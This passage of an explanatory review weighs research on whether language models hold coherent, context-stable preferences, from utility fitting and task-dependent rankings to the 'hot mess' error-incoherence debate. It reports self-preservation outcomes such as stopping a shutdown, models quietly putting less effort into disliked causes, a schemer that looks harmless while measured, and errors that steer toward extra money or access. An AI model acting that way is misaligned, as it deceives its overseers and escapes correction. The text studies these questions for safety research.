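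The objection is too strong here. Shah's function can treat every situation differently, but Mazeika and colleagues had to give the kayak the same utility distribution in every comparison. They also tested the utilities on choices they hadn't used to fit them. A model that answered at random, or whose preferences were full of cycles, would have failed that test.

But Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven newer models in the same way and predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average. They predicted 93.6% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, which leaves the measure little room to detect further gains from capability.

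A ranking can also predict most choices and still miss a pattern in the rest. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for such patterns by having seven open-weight models compare jokes, city populations, isotope half-lives, and people whom a runaway car might kill. If a model's choices follow a single ranking with equal noise on every item, and it chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time, it should choose A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Nearly every model broke this rule by more than noise could explain, even when the wording and order of the questions stayed the same.

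For example, GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Mazeika and colleagues' utility model is more flexible because it allows a different amount of noise for each outcome, but it can't reproduce this cycle either. The person with the highest average utility would have to win more than half of the comparisons with each of the others.

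Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several consistent rankings and switches between them from one answer to the next. Simon Goldstein's imagined model, whose most likely answers form a cycle, works the same way. A mixture of up to five rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did, especially for the car dilemmas and the half-lives. The number of rankings did not consistently fall as models got larger. Gemma 4 31B needed only one for the dilemmas but about three for the jokes, while the smaller Gemma 3 12B needed about two for the dilemmas and one for the jokes.

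A model that produces several rankings doesn't necessarily have several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among 50 American cities by population in some of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion about Denver. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no independent evidence that the separate rankings exist inside the models, and that correlated errors could produce similar patterns.

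### Why the results don't contradict each other

A model can fail the ladder test even if its preferences contain no cycles. Suppose the assistant chooses the plain hall over $500 in 90% of trials and the better hall over $500 in 80%, and always chooses the better hall over the plain one. Its majority choices rank the better hall first, the plain hall second and the money last, so they contain no cycle. The curve still fails, because the assistant chooses the better hall over the money less often than it chooses the plain one. Cycle rates can therefore be below 1% while many ladder curves fail.

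*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found a similar contrast when it tested twelve models on financial portfolios. The models' rankings were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. But when a model compared two portfolios, adding a third that was plainly worse than one of them could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. Moving a portfolio to a different place in the list could also change the value the model gave it.

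The studies also tested different models. Mazeika and colleagues tested models from half a billion to 405 billion parameters, and the smallest could barely hold a conversation. Ajayi and colleagues' smallest model had 3 billion parameters, and they mainly compared sizes within one recent family. Coherence could improve a great deal as very weak models become competent, then depend more on how developers train them.

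The comparison is even harder because the studies handled reasoning differently. Mazeika and colleagues asked models for an immediate one-letter answer, Wang and colleagues mixed models that reasoned with models that didn't, and only Ajayi and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same model.

Capable models seem to avoid outright preference cycles better than weak ones, at least when they answer short questions, but they still contradict themselves in subtler ways. This gives some support to the prediction that capability and coherence go together, but less to the claim that capability produces coherence, because developers also train for consistency directly. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, expect coherence to keep rising partly for that reason, citing training that rewards a model for behaving the same way when only an irrelevant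 detail of the prompt changes. A newer model might therefore be more coherent because developers trained it to be, whether or not its greater capability required coherence.

All three main studies also measure coherence within one way of eliciting preferences. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a ranking to answers about pairs of outcomes, then tested it on more answers of the same kind. Ajayi and colleagues changed the outcomes but kept the format. Wang and colleagues added real professional tasks, but they looked for cycles in those tasks and in the questions separately. Coherence within one context may not extend even to a different style of answer. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between the values that models expressed in short answers and in long ones.

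A model can also rank options consistently without having a standing goal. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models tended to avoid real estate tasks when they could choose something else. No model had the chance to give up something now to get better tasks later, so the results don't show whether any would.

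## Whether a model's preferences stay the same when its task changes

A model that answers a questionnaire consistently might still rank the same outcomes differently when it writes a news article. If it had a standing goal, at least part of its ranking should stay the same when the task changes. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 1.2 million choices by five models for differences in ranking between tasks.

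### The same question inside five tasks

Trhlik and colleagues took two kinds of question from earlier studies, about which of two countries is better in some respect and about which of two outcomes the model prefers. In the neutral version, the prompt contained only the question. In the other four versions, they opened the prompt by telling the model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a personal video (a vlog). They ended the prompt by telling it to reason within that task, and it had to choose A or B after at most 768 tokens of reasoning.

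Earlier researchers had checked that preferences survive rewording, reordering the options and adding irrelevant text, but none of these changes gives the model a different task. Assigning a persona changes too much, because a model told to answer as a retired farmer may give a farmer's answers just to follow instructions. Trhlik and colleagues changed the task without telling the model to be anyone else, though the vlog script comes close, since the model writes it in the voice of the person who will read it aloud.

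### Better vibes and longer lives

The country questions covered 15 countries and six traits. Four traits were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and two, democracy and life expectancy, were more factual. For each trait and each pair of contexts, the researchers tested whether a model's choices differed by more than chance would explain. They found a significant difference in 37% of 300 comparisons. If context made no difference, about 5% would have been significant by chance.

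In further checks on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, changing the context produced significant differences in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). Rewording the instructions did so in 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, did so in 8 of 150 (5%).

On matters of taste, all five models also leaned towards rich "Global North" countries in the neutral version and towards "Global South" countries in the vlog version, relative to their own averages. Llama 70B, for example, ranked Northern countries an average of 2.7 places above Southern ones in the neutral version, but only 0.7 places above them in the vlog version. On the factual traits, its gap was 7.5 places in every context.

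The differences didn't depend on the model reasoning about its role before answering. When Llama had to answer immediately and only the opening line changed, 41 of 60 comparisons differed. Trhlik and colleagues point out that Llama's answers were also less noisy without reasoning, which makes differences easier to detect.

### Lives, money and shutdown

For the second kind of question, the researchers used 50 outcomes, most of them from Mazeika and colleagues' list, and fitted a separate set of utilities for each context. The broad order hardly changed. The average correlation between a model's rankings in two contexts was 0.96, and nuclear war and mass extinction ranked near the bottom in every context.

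A correlation over such a varied list can be high even if many neighboring outcomes swap ranks. On average across the models, 60.8% of outcomes had a significantly different rank in at least one pair of contexts. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared preventing an AI from copying and modifying itself with averting one human death, separately for each of seven world regions. It ranked restricting the AI above averting a death for six regions in the school essay, two in the vlog, and none in the other contexts, including the neutral question.

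Exchange rates between outcomes also changed with context. For every pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided the highest rate across the five contexts by the lowest, and the median ratio was 2.47. The ratio would be about that large if, in a school essay, saving 100 dogs had 3 times the utility of receiving $10,000, but only 1.2 times in a Reddit post. Some of this variation is noise, because the highest of five imperfect estimates will exceed the lowest even if the true rate is the same in every context.

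Four of the 50 outcomes concerned the model's own fate, such as stopping an attempt to shut it down. The paper lists self-preservation among the unstable subjects, and these outcomes did move up and down the full ranking when the context changed. But both Llama models and Qwen3 30B kept the four in the same order relative to each other in every context, and Claude at most swapped two adjacent ones. Only Mistral Small 4 reordered them more than that.

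### Whether the most capable model shifted most

Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable, had the largest number of significant differences on the country questions, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, had the fewest. This might suggest that capability makes preferences depend more on context, the opposite of what the coherence argument predicts.

| Model | Country comparisons that differed, of 60 | Outcome ranks that differed | Average change in rank | Median shift in exchange rates |
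|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 12.0% | 2.7 places | 1.69× |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 | 17.6% | 2.9 places | 2.49× |
| Qwen3 30B | 21 | 29.4% | 3.0 places | 2.33× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 | 17.4% | 1.5 places | 2.15× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 33.0% | 2.6 places | 3.68× |

Five models are too few to establish a trend. Even if capability made no difference, the most capable model would have the highest count and the least capable the lowest about one time in 20. The models also differ in their developers and training.

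The first two columns also count any difference the test could detect, however small. Small differences are easy to detect when a model answers the same way nearly every time. Claude's answers on life expectancy were this consistent. It favored the same country in every context for 104 of the 105 pairs (all except Saudi Arabia against the United States), yet 6 of its 10 comparisons between contexts were significant. On the 50 outcomes, Claude had almost three times as many significant changes in rank as the small Llama, but the average change was about the same size. Claude did change the most on exchange rates, which measure the size of changes. Much of that change involved money, because Claude ranked being in debt unusually high in Reddit posts.

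### A speechwriter or a change of mind

A speechwriter who works for two rival candidates will praise a tax for one and attack it for the other. Her speeches alone won't show whether she has no opinion about the tax, or has a firm opinion but wants just as firmly to give each client a good speech.

The models' answers are similarly ambiguous. A model may have no standing preference about countries and produce whatever usually follows "Reddit post" in its training text, or it may have a standing preference for writing what suits each task. Trhlik and colleagues say they can't distinguish a change in a model's preferences from a change in its estimate of what the user expects.

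All five models shifted in the same direction, but this would happen whether they were adapting to their audiences or imitating the same Reddit posts. Predicting their choices in a new context, such as a legal brief, wouldn't distinguish the two explanations either, since a model that did either well should match the typical brief.

It would help to have the model make a separate decision while it writes the Reddit post, such as choosing which of the two countries receives a real donation, in a message that no reader of the post will see. If the donation went to the same country whatever the model was writing, the model would have a preference that its writing didn't always show. The preference itself would have changed with the task if the donation went to whichever country the post favored.

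A harder test would let the model influence a different task. Suppose it is writing a news article that favors Japan, and it can edit the instructions for a later Reddit post that would otherwise favor Brazil. A model whose goal is for Japan to win, even if only while writing the article, has a reason to change those instructions, whereas a model whose goal is to suit each text to its readers does not. Edits that followed no pattern would suggest that the model had no preference about the later post.

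A preference for suiting each task would be a standing goal, like the goal of following instructions, but it is very different from wanting Japan to win everywhere. It must also be possible to predict something from it, because any set of shifting choices could be described as a constant preference that specifies what to choose when, as with Häggström's paperclip machine.

### What models say and what they choose

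Answering questions about its values and deciding a case are also different tasks for a model. Researchers call its answers *stated preferences* and the pattern in its decisions *revealed preferences*.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ranked 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, for each of 24 models, first by the model's choices between pairs of values and then by its choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side every time, the match between the two rankings varied widely from model to model. The match improved a great deal when the models could also answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the questions about pairs of values. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

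The improvement came from leaving out the neutral answers, which made up between 48% and 100% of a model's replies to the abstract questions. In the remaining comparisons the model had chosen one value over another, so some firm priorities seem to carry over from the questionnaire to the dilemmas. But when the models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Some gave so many neutral answers that hardly any decisions were left to rank. This suggests that many models have no complete ranking of these values, like an agent with preference gaps. It isn't good evidence that their values conflict between the two tasks.

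The relation to capability also changed with the method. Among the 16 models with a score on a general capability index, more capable models matched better when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers (a correlation of 0.58). The other two methods showed no clear relation.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This rarely made the model's choices match its ranking more closely and often made the match worse, including in every Claude model they tested. If a model had already been acting on its ranking, restating it should not have made the match worse.

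Medical decisions allow a more exact comparison, because one can calculate what a given set of values implies. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks, which covered heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. For each patient, the model estimated the probability of illness. In a separate query, it diagnosed illness, ruled it out or deferred the decision.

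Suppose the probability of illness is 20%, and the penalties are 1 for a false alarm, 6 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. Diagnosing illness then has an expected penalty of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and ruling it out has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so deferring is the best choice. Yamin and colleagues inferred the penalties that best explained each model's decisions, and also asked the model what penalties it would use.

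The general costs that models reported for each task predicted between 24% and 58% of their decisions, depending on the model. Costs fitted to those same decisions matched between 61% and 82% of them. Being fitted to the decisions gave these costs an advantage, and some models deferred so often that their choices were easy to predict. Even so, the models' reports of their own values were a poor guide to what they would do.

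Yamin and colleagues added to the prompt the probability of illness that the model had itself estimated in the separate query. The model then deferred less, as if it now assigned a higher cost to deferring, even though the patient and the evidence were the same. Its decisions also became more consistent, with fitted costs now matching 85% to 100% of them. The model was therefore more coherent within each version of the task than across the two versions.

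When the researchers told models which costs to use, the costs implied by the models' decisions usually moved in the right direction, but sometimes stopped short of the target, overshot it or moved the wrong way. This partly supports Christiano's view that people can control what a system wants by changing the prompt.

Models' explanations of single choices are more accurate, though still unreliable. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between options described by four attributes, such as two drugs that differ in safety and efficacy. A simple formula fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new ones. The attribute a model named as most important was also the most important one in the formula about 61% of the time.

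### Whether preferences affect the work

A model's stated preferences might be sincere, in some sense, yet never affect how it does a task. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested five unnamed leading models on their preferences among 72 possible recipients of donations. They measured the preferences first, then looked for them in separate conversations, so that a model couldn't simply stay consistent with its earlier answers.

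When a user asked a model which of two recipients to donate to, the ranking implied by its advice closely matched its own preferences, with a correlation between 0.94 and 0.98. A close match is not very surprising, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are similar questions, and the prompt described the choice as subjective. Models also refused more often to give advice when the recipients ranked lower in their preferences.

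The effect nearly disappeared when models had to earn the donation. Slama and colleagues gave models reading-comprehension questions and told them that correct answers would help a user win money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. In the model with the strongest link between preference and accuracy, accuracy ranged only from 88.9% to 89.5%. On longer tasks that required web searches or breaking into practice computer systems, none of the five models did significantly better for its five favorite recipients than for its five least favorite. Slama and colleagues caution that these tests were too small to detect a slight effect.

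They suggest that training models to be helpful may override other preferences, or that the preferences may be learned associations with little effect on behavior. If the first explanation is right, the preference for doing the task well holds across these contexts, while a preference for one charity over another affects only what the model says about charities. That is roughly what one would expect of a system with task goals. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also reports a gap between seven models' fitted utilities and their behavior.

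*Value Leakage* (2026), by contrast, reports that how long models persisted in a task leading to a donation depended on who would receive it. Persistence may be a more sensitive measure of preference than success, since a model can put in extra effort and still fail. If the result holds for longer tasks, a model could put less effort into helping a cause it dislikes, and the user could have no easy way to notice.

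Models' answers to questions also don't fully match how they play games with money. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers, then used them to predict play in the last round of several games. The predictions were off most consistently about the model's own payoff, while the effects on the partner's payoff varied with the game and the model. Planning for later rounds can't explain the mismatch, because there were none. Federal Reserve researchers Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models split money equally in simple allocation games, but that reframing a game, for instance by hiding its social setting, changed their choices.

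### One character among many

The persona view, which Amodei draws on, would explain many of these shifts. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that a model learns many characters because predicting text requires predicting the people in it. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which is the one users mostly deal with. They credit the idea to several earlier writers.

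The account fits the insecure-code experiments, since a person who secretly plants security holes is more likely to be malicious in other ways. It also fits an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements saying that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, without showing it any German answers. When they prompted the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. Studies of models' internal workings add some support, because models represent the Assistant with many of the same features they use for people in stories.

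On this view, coherent preferences belong mainly to the characters a network plays, such as the Assistant. The Assistant could have the same preferences wherever it appears even if the network has no single preference ranking, just as a novelist's characters can each want something definite without agreeing with one another. A character could also have a lasting goal and pursue it in every task where the network plays that character. If another task brought out a different character, the network would stop pursuing that goal, so the motivation of the network as a whole would depend on context even though the character's did not.

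The persona view is consistent with two explanations of the Reddit posts. The model might still have been acting as the Assistant, writing in a Reddit user's voice as the speechwriter would, or the opening line might have led it to adopt a Reddit user's persona instead. In the second case, preferences that tend to occur together in real people should change together. A model that became more relaxed about debt in Reddit posts should also take on other opinions common on Reddit, including ones unrelated to the post.

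If later training settles a model on one character, it should also make the model steadier across contexts. Trhlik and colleagues looked at this in a side experiment, in which models wrote free-form texts and software scored the texts for emotion and personality. They ranked the models on each trait and measured how far each model's rank moved between contexts. After later training, the small Llama's ranks moved less than before, but Qwen3 30B's moved more. The differences in the underlying scores were tiny, so this is weak evidence either way.

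Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network might have goals of its own, beyond those of the characters it plays, and play the Assistant only as a means to them. Anthropic also asks whether the persona view will remain accurate as later training becomes longer and more intensive, which could make models less like characters from text. A goal of the network's own could persist through every change of task, but a questionnaire might never detect it, because the answers would still come from whichever character the network was playing.

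## Whether the errors of capable models point to one goal

A goal that a model never mentions might still show in its mistakes. If an assistant helping a couple plan their wedding had a hidden goal of raising a firm's profits, its mistakes would tend to favor expensive caterers and the firm's own clients. Without such a goal, its mistakes would be less likely to lean in that direction.

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) predicted that the failures of very capable AI would mostly be incoherent rather than directed at one goal. On his "hot mess theory", more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He had noticed that when language models misbehaved, they were usually doing something ill-conceived, and a small change in the wording of the prompt could make them do something else. They were almost never pursuing a definite goal in place of their instructions.

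### Crows, companies and sea anemones

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea by asking 14 acquaintances, all with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organizations and AI models, the entries ranked as more intelligent were also ranked as less coherent.

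The survey's rankings for intelligence were similar, but those for coherence differed greatly. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and suggests another explanation for its result. A crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less coherent because people understand fewer of the things it does.

His question also combined how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behavior with how far the entity avoided undermining itself. A large company may do badly on the first because it pursues many goals, even if its departments rarely work against each other. The survey therefore shows that a few scientists find intelligent entities hard to sum up with one goal, which is weak evidence about whether they have one.

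### Two ways to order the wrong number of chairs

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to replace these opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question many times and split their error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

*Bias* is the distance between a model's average answer to a question and the right answer. *Variance* is how widely its answers scatter around their average. *Error-incoherence* is the fraction of the model's total error on a set of questions that comes from variance.

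Suppose two assistants order chairs for weddings with 100 guests, and each is wrong by 10 chairs every time.

| Orders | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 90 or 110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

Hägele and colleagues compare errors like the first assistant's to consistently pursuing a wrong goal, and errors like the second's to industrial accidents.

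### Thirty attempts at each question

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept being disconnected. Each model attempted every question at least 30 times. For the software repairs, they compared which automated tests the code passed on each attempt.

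Models' errors were more scattered on questions they reasoned about for longer and on coding tasks where they took more actions. Among attempts at the same question, longer ones were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were more scattered.

As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less scattered on easy questions and more scattered on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

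Averaging o4-mini's answers in groups divided their variance by roughly the size of the group, so averages of 32 answers had about one thirty-second of the original variance. An agent can rarely do this with its actions, because actions such as sending an email can't be averaged.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks finished closer to that point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

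### A score that rises as models improve

Part of the result on model size comes from the measure. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues point out in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) that when a model usually answers a multiple-choice question correctly, the formula counts nearly all its error as variance. A model that is right eight times in nine gets the maximum score for incoherence, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times in nine and the right answer once scores only 0.125.

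Over a whole set of questions, error-incoherence is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number of wrong answers. Two invented models, each answering ten questions nine times, show the effect:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, of 90 | 55 | 5 |
| Answers that differ from its usual one | 10 | 5 |
| Error-incoherence | about 18% | about 100% |

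The small model gives the same wrong answer every time on five questions, which accounts for 45 of its errors. The large model changes its answer half as often and has no consistent errors, so its score is far higher.

The coding version has the same tendency. If a model passes a single software test with probability p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). The total error is 1 − p, so error-incoherence is p. If the model's pass rate rises from 10% to 90%, its error-incoherence also rises from 10% to 90%.

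Graham and colleagues reanalyzed the original data with four other measures, including how often two attempts at a question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four measures fell from the smallest to the largest model in every family. Larger models gave conflicting answers less often, even where error-incoherence rose.

The result on length holds up better. Models are usually right less often on the questions they reason about longest, so this flaw should have made errors on those questions look less scattered, but Hägele and colleagues found that they were more scattered. It still isn't clear that longer reasoning causes the scatter. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one can, whichever model does the reasoning. Hägele and colleagues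 also assume that the answer keys contain no mistakes, but mistakes could contribute too. If an easy question had the wrong answer marked as correct, a strong model would miss it in the same way every time, which would make errors on easy questions look more systematic.

### Newer models

Graham and colleagues also tested 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including the more recent GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They asked each of 175 questions 20 times and had another model group the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at once. On average, a model took the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Sonnet 4, by contrast, had switched sides on almost every attempt at one of Hägele and colleagues' questions about disconnection, but the two results aren't directly comparable. That question was among the most variable in its set, while Graham and colleagues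 chose questions on which a coherent model would have little reason to change its position.

Models trained on insecure code, as in Betley's experiment, were much less consistent, giving the equivalent of about 2.4 positions per question. When asked about goals its developers hadn't intended, one model gave maximum power as its goal in one answer and making the world a better place in another. So hostility that spreads across many subjects need not come from one goal. The training also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test by 16 points, so general damage to the model may explain some of the contradictions.

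A model with stable opinions may still produce inconsistent work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that agents' results were only modestly consistent from one run to the next, and that reasoning models had improved less in reliability than in accuracy. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) ran later models five times on each of a set of difficult programming tasks. Scores for the same task typically varied by 7.3 points for GPT-6 Astra, 13.6 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 16.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. Opus got full marks at least once on more tasks than Astra (47 against 36), but got them on all five runs for fewer tasks (9 against 15). These figures show that strong models still vary a good deal between runs, but not whether their failures tend toward a particular outcome.

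### From scattered errors to no goal

The LessWrong user RobertM criticized the paper's conclusions in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of this model's error is variance, but RobertM asked why that should reassure anyone that it won't pursue a harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would still be much safer, because any goal it pursued against its training would not be consistent between copies or over time.

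Errors can be almost entirely incoherent by this measure and still favor one outcome over many decisions. Suppose the second assistant orders 91 or 111 chairs instead of 90 or 110. Its average order is now one chair too many, so its bias² is 1, its variance is still 100, and its error-incoherence is 99%. Over 1,000 weddings, the random errors mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 300 chairs in either direction, while the bias adds 1,000 chairs. If the firm sells chairs, it profits from this bias, though nobody would notice it in a single order.

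A system can also pursue one goal and fail at random. Hägele and colleagues' small networks headed for the same lowest point from thousands of starting positions, which is enough to count as wanting it in the behaviorist sense, yet random variation still made up a growing share of their error as they improved. Randomness is sometimes even the best way to pursue a goal, as one of RobertM's commenters observed of games. A good rock-paper-scissors player, for example, randomizes her throws because she wants to win.

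Consistent error doesn't show that a system has a goal either. A model that always gives the same wrong boiling point for ethanol has a bias without having a goal. RobertM made a related objection to the experiment with small networks, arguing that the smallest ones missed the lowest point because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were heading somewhere else.

The choice of target also matters, because bias measures distance from what the tester wants. A model with the standing goal of answering correctly would have little bias, and nearly all its remaining errors could be variance. A model with the goal of making the firm money would have no reason to get a chemistry question wrong. Sohl-Dickstein argued that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias because it would reliably produce an outcome nobody had asked for, but this is true only if the test gives it an occasion to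 act. RobertM commented that a schemer could look scattered and friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it. This seems right, since a schemer by definition behaves well until it has a reason not to.

Scattered failures on long tasks may also have several causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes between agents that lose track of their goal, agents that never check for danger, and agents whose values are wrong. The post proposes repeating the relevant instruction just before the bad decision. If the agent then behaves well, it probably had the right values but lost track of its goal. That would be a failure to persist within a task, and it would not show whether the agent pursues any goal from one task to the next.

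In a partial defense of the paper, David Johnston argued that if skill generalized further than the intended goal, a capable model would tend to fail consistently, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin. Scattered errors are therefore some evidence against a strong unintended goal. Johnston thought a well-calibrated summary would call the evidence extremely weak. That is probably fair for models tested mainly on exam questions and software repairs, where they could do little to advance most unintended goals.

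The researchers have narrowed their claims. One of them acknowledged that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results implied for superintelligence. They now use the term "error-incoherence" and, in their revised summary, describe the relationship between intelligence and scattered errors as inconsistent. Sohl-Dickstein also expects smarter models to act more like optimizers of the outcomes they were trained to achieve, and his claim is about what happens when they fail to achieve those outcomes.

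Developers may also train for the wrong outcome. Hägele and colleagues don't think this affected their tasks much, but they worry that consistent errors would dominate in cases where it has a larger effect. An assistant rewarded for acquiring extra access in most of its training environments might keep acquiring it very reliably.

Their measure compares repeated attempts at the same question, so even a large bias on every task wouldn't show that the errors served a common goal. To look for such a goal, researchers could collect an assistant's mistakes on many unrelated jobs and check who or what benefits from them. If the errors in server management and wedding planning both tended to leave the assistant with more money or access than the jobs required, that would suggest a common motive, even if each job's errors looked random on their own. The researchers would also need to rule out a shared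 habit, for instance by including jobs where extra money or access wouldn't advance the suspected goal.
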